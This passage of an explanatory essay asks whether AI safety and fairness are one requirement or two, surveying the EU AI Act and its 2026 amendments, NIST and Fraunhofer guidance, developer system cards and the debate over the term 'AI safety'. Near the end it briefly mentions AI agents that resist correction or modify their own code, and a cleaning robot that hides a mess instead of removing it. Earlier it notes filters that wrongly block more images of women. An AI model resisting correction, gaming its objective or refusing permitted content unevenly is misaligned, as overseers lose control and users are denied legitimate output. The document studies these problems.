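The last reason has the weakest support. In one of their examples, a method for reconciling conflicting training signals improved a model that both labelled the objects in a scene and estimated their distance. But those tasks have much in common, and Zietlow and colleagues found that fairness penalties on image classifiers often made results worse for every group. The other reasons have better support. Dai and Xiao cite a test of nine language models on political questions, in which refusing to answer scored 100% for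 safety but poorly for usefulness, so a developer who tracked only safety would have missed the problem.

No system could meet contradictory requirements if all of them were hard limits, so Dai and Xiao propose tolerances. With tolerances, even a failed test can be informative. For example, Z passes the first section's limit on the difference between miss rates but fails its limit on their ratio. A developer who tested only the difference would stop at Z. Testing the ratio as well would lead the developer to look for ways to find more of the people in B, and the count of people missed would be a reason not to do so by switching to Y.

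## Do laws, standards and organisations treat them as one requirement or two?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets both safety and fairness requirements for "high-risk" AI systems sold in the European Union. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, credit scoring or emergency triage. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products that need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The duties are largely the same for both groups, so the maker of a hiring tool has to run a risk process similar to a safety engineer's, and the maker of a medical device has to check for discrimination.

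### One risk process and two further duties

The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires a provider (the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market) to identify the system's risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", estimate them, take measures against them and keep reviewing them for as long as the system is in use. Fundamental rights include freedom from discrimination. The provider must therefore manage the risk of a discriminatory loan refusal, which is not a harm under ISO/IEC's definition, through the same process as the risk of a missed tumour.

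The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable for each hazard as well as for the system overall. How much this protects a small group depends on how the provider lists the hazards. System X from the first section misses 2% of people in group A and 20% in group B, or 3.8% overall. If the list has one entry, "person not detected", the provider might accept the overall rate of 3.8%. If it has a separate entry for people in group B, the provider has to justify missing 20% of them. Article 9 doesn't require a separate entry for every group, but providers must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups.

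Article 9 also discourages levelling down, at least where the errors are dangerous. Providers must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and system W does the opposite, closing the gap by missing 162 more people in group A. The choice between X and Y is harder, because Y has no gap but misses two more people. For that choice, Article 9 gives only a general instruction to consider how the Act's requirements interact and achieve "an appropriate balance" in meeting them. Providers must also test against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever fairness measure the finished system passes.

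The Commission's text of *Article 10* requires providers to examine their datasets for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures against any they find. This closely links safety and fairness. If a dataset contains too few children for a medical tool to work on them, the provider must act because of the danger, even if nobody has proved discrimination.

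The data must also be "sufficiently representative". Article 10 does not specify which of the earlier meanings of "representative" applies, but it requires data that have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on and that reflect the place and conditions of use. This is closer to covering conditions than to requiring equal numbers. However, many of the gaps in earlier sections came from cut-offs, training methods or small images. Examining a dataset won't necessarily reveal those gaps, so providers have to look for them under Article 9.

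Article 15 sets a separate duty to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 15 does not require a figure for each group, but Article 13, on transparency, requires one "when appropriate". Providers must also protect systems against adversarial examples. Adversarial training helps with this but can widen performance gaps between classes, so a measure taken to comply with Article 15 can create a problem under Article 9 or 10.

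Article 15 mentions bias only in connection with feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning trains on the results of its own biased decisions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck, treats such loops as a robustness problem because they make new data differ from the original training data.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police spend 60% of their patrol hours in the first and therefore record 60% of offences there. If software then assigns patrol hours in proportion to the square of recorded offences, the first district's share rises to 69% in the first round and 84% in the second. Its residents are policed more heavily even though crime there is no higher, while crimes in the other district go unnoticed.

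The technical standards that will spell out these duties divide them more than the Act does. A guide to data governance by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, lists separate European draft standards on trustworthiness, dataset quality and managing bias.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

A provider needs to know people's ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups, but EU data protection law restricts the use of that information. The law's "special categories" of data also include religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. Comparing error rates for children and adults therefore needs no special permission, though ordinary data protection rules still apply.

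The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use special categories to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Its preamble gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits, where bias could shut some groups out of public services. The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

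- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date methods, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes sooner.
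- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

Some of these conditions make bias harder to measure. The American hospital discussed earlier had records for only 42 Black patients, too few for a useful miss rate. A European hospital with so few would want to pool its records with those of other hospitals, but the ban on sharing, read literally, rules this out under Article 4a. The duty to delete also makes Article 9's continuous review harder. If an update reopens a gap between groups after the provider has deleted the group labels, the provider needs new labels to detect it.

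These safeguards partly address Cooper and Abrams's objection to data collection as surveillance. They limit what happens to the data afterwards, but they don't give people a say in whether their data is collected. For the organisations that Article 4a added, the permission also creates no duty to look for bias.

### What changed in 2026

The Commission proposed the amendments to the Act in November 2025, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026. They postponed Articles 9 and 15, along with the other duties for high-risk systems, but did not otherwise change the two articles. The table gives both the original and the amended dates, which *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, lists side by side.

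| Rule | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive data for finding bias in high-risk systems | With the high-risk duties | 27 July 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

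The permission to use sensitive data took effect more than a year before the duty it was designed for. Legislators intended the permission to come first so that providers could prepare. They postponed the duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

A system already on the market when the Act's duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. This gives a provider a reason to leave a flawed system unchanged, because a redesign that closes a gap between groups could end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

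The amendments also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude components used only for convenience or user assistance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a voice assistant in a medical device understands some accents badly, but nobody is in danger when it fails. Under the product rules it is not high-risk, so its maker has no duty under Article 10 to check it for bias. For AI inside products, the Act's fairness duties therefore usually apply only where there is a danger to health or safety.

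Cars, the product with the best-documented gap of this kind, are largely outside the Act. They follow their own safety legislation, which is due to adopt requirements like those in Articles 8 to 15 later, so Articles 9, 10 and 15 do not directly apply to a pedestrian detector that misses children. The amendments moved machinery into the same category. The Commission must write new "health and safety requirements" for AI in machines, reflecting those in the Act, and these should cover a factory robot that fails to detect short workers. It is less clear how they will treat unfairness that injures nobody.

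By August 2027 the Commission must also identify cases where other product law already gives equivalent protection, so that parts of the Act need not apply. A law on medical devices might match the Act on safety but not on discrimination. The amendment therefore requires that no exemption lower the overall level of protection.

Enforcement remains divided. A market surveillance authority, which checks whether products are safe, holds the documents on each system. Bodies that enforce rights, including the right to non-discrimination, must request the documents from that authority, which has to supply them without undue delay. The rights bodies can still approach a company directly where other laws give them that power.

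The new bans also affect the filters discussed earlier. A provider may not sell an image generator that foreseeably produces intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the generator has adequate safeguards, such as refusal training and filters. The legislators justified the ban partly by the harm such images do to women. But it does not prohibit filters that wrongly block more images of women than of men.

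### Two voluntary frameworks

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its best-known general guidance is voluntary and comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that guidance, lists "safe" and "fair with harmful bias managed" as two of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST takes its definition of "safe" from an international standard, under which a system should not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Unequal treatment that endangers none of these therefore falls only under fairness.

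When the characteristics conflict, NIST advises organisations to balance them according to how the system will be used. It acknowledges that an analysis can show how large a trade-off is, but not which side to favour. That choice depends on people's values, and the organisation should make it openly and be able to justify it. For system X or Y, this would mean publishing the two extra misses and the 18-point gap, along with the reason for the choice.

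NIST may change the fairness half of its framework. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for companies, reports that the White House's AI Action Plan calls for removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the agency's page on the guidance, says that NIST is revising it. It is not yet known whether the revision will keep managed bias as a characteristic. RiskTemplate advises companies to keep testing for bias either way, because laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act still apply.

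*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) divides the subject more finely, into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The catalogue, from the Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis in Germany, is for developers and auditors. For each dimension, the assessor establishes how much protection the application needs, then analyses the risks, sets criteria, lists measures and reaches a verdict.

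A pedestrian detector that misses children would come up under at least three of the catalogue's dimensions. The gap between children and adults belongs to fairness, the misses themselves to reliability, and the car's ability to stop safely anyway to functional safety, which is part of safety and security. Three specialists could each find their own part acceptable, so someone has to notice the connection in the catalogue's last step, an assessment across all the dimensions. That is late, because by then each dimension has its own measures and verdict. A team that expects a conflict would do better to compare the measures before adopting them, as with the two shields in the last section.

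### A government institute and the developers

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This was a narrower remit than when it was founded in 2023, when it also planned to evaluate AI's effects on society. The change affected who studies bias, but British equality law still applies to companies that use AI.

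Developers have covered safety and fairness together in system cards, the reports they publish about the testing of new models. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, the chapter on safeguards covered bias as well as harmful requests and child safety. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, included a test of stereotypes among its safety evaluations. Both companies used BBQ, a set of questions that come in ambiguous and clear versions, like those Taraghi and colleagues used.

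However, the bias results had less influence on release. Both companies had published frameworks that tied stricter safeguards to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but neither framework had a threshold for bias. BBQ also doesn't cover unequal refusals, so developers would have to report refusal rates for each group too.

### Does "AI safety" include fairness?

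Researchers have argued for years about whether safety and fairness are one requirement or two. In 2019 the organisers of *Approaches to Understanding AI*, a session at a workshop on fairness and ethics, described ethics, fairness and safety as approaches with very different academic backgrounds, and asked whether some of their aims were incompatible. The argument has since sharpened because many people now use "AI safety" to mean preventing advanced AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe.

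In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a broader meaning of "AI safety". They say the narrow meaning excludes researchers who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and leads people who doubt the extinction scenarios to resist safety measures in general. They also see AI safety as a continuation of safety research on aircraft, medicines and computer networks, which dealt with the failures of existing technology.

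To support this, they searched two databases of scientific papers up to November 2023, added papers linked to 11 influential ones, and selected 383 from 2,783 candidates. The papers addressed eight types of risk, most often noise and outliers in data, and least often undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that resist correction or modify their own code.

The review shows that many researchers work on the safety of present-day systems, but it gives little direct support for counting fairness as safety. None of the eight types names bias or unfairness. The method may partly explain this, because the search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which a paper on unequal error rates may not contain. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out papers about very particular applications, and many studies of fairness examine a single hiring tool or court. The word "robust" would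 also have brought in extra papers on noise and outliers, since statisticians use it for any method that copes with bad data. We therefore can't use the search to judge how large a part of safety research fairness is.

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues drew a narrower boundary in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of the field's founding papers. They concentrated on accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design", and named fairness, privacy and security as separate concerns about AI. Their reason was practical. Accidents raise technical problems of their own, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase or from hiding a mess instead of removing it, and methods for comparing groups do not solve these. (Their definition is broader than their list of problems, though. A hiring tool that discriminates although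 nobody meant it to is also unintended, harmful and badly designed.)

People who reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes also argue that catastrophes are more severe than other harms. A court can compensate someone for a discriminatory decision, but nobody can undo an extinction, and few people work on preventing one. If "safety" covers every harm, a company can cite a good score on stereotypes as evidence of its commitment to safety while neglecting the larger danger. They also argue that an institute that rules on bias may lose political support it needs for other work, because people disagree far more about what is fair than about whether mass death is bad.

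The severity argument is a good reason to give catastrophic risks their own staff and budget, but a weaker reason to remove fairness from safety altogether, because some unfairness kills people. A car that fails to detect children more often than adults can kill a child, and that death is as irreversible for the child as any catastrophe. The political argument applies mainly to disputed cases, such as a preference for graduates of famous universities, but hardly anyone would defend a car that is worse at detecting children.

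Under a broad definition of safety, a company could give one team a single budget for both bias and bioweapons, and the team could spend all of it on whichever problem seems more urgent. The AI Act is less exposed to this weakness because a provider must put both kinds of risk through one process but cannot make up for failing to examine its data for bias by doing well on robustness.
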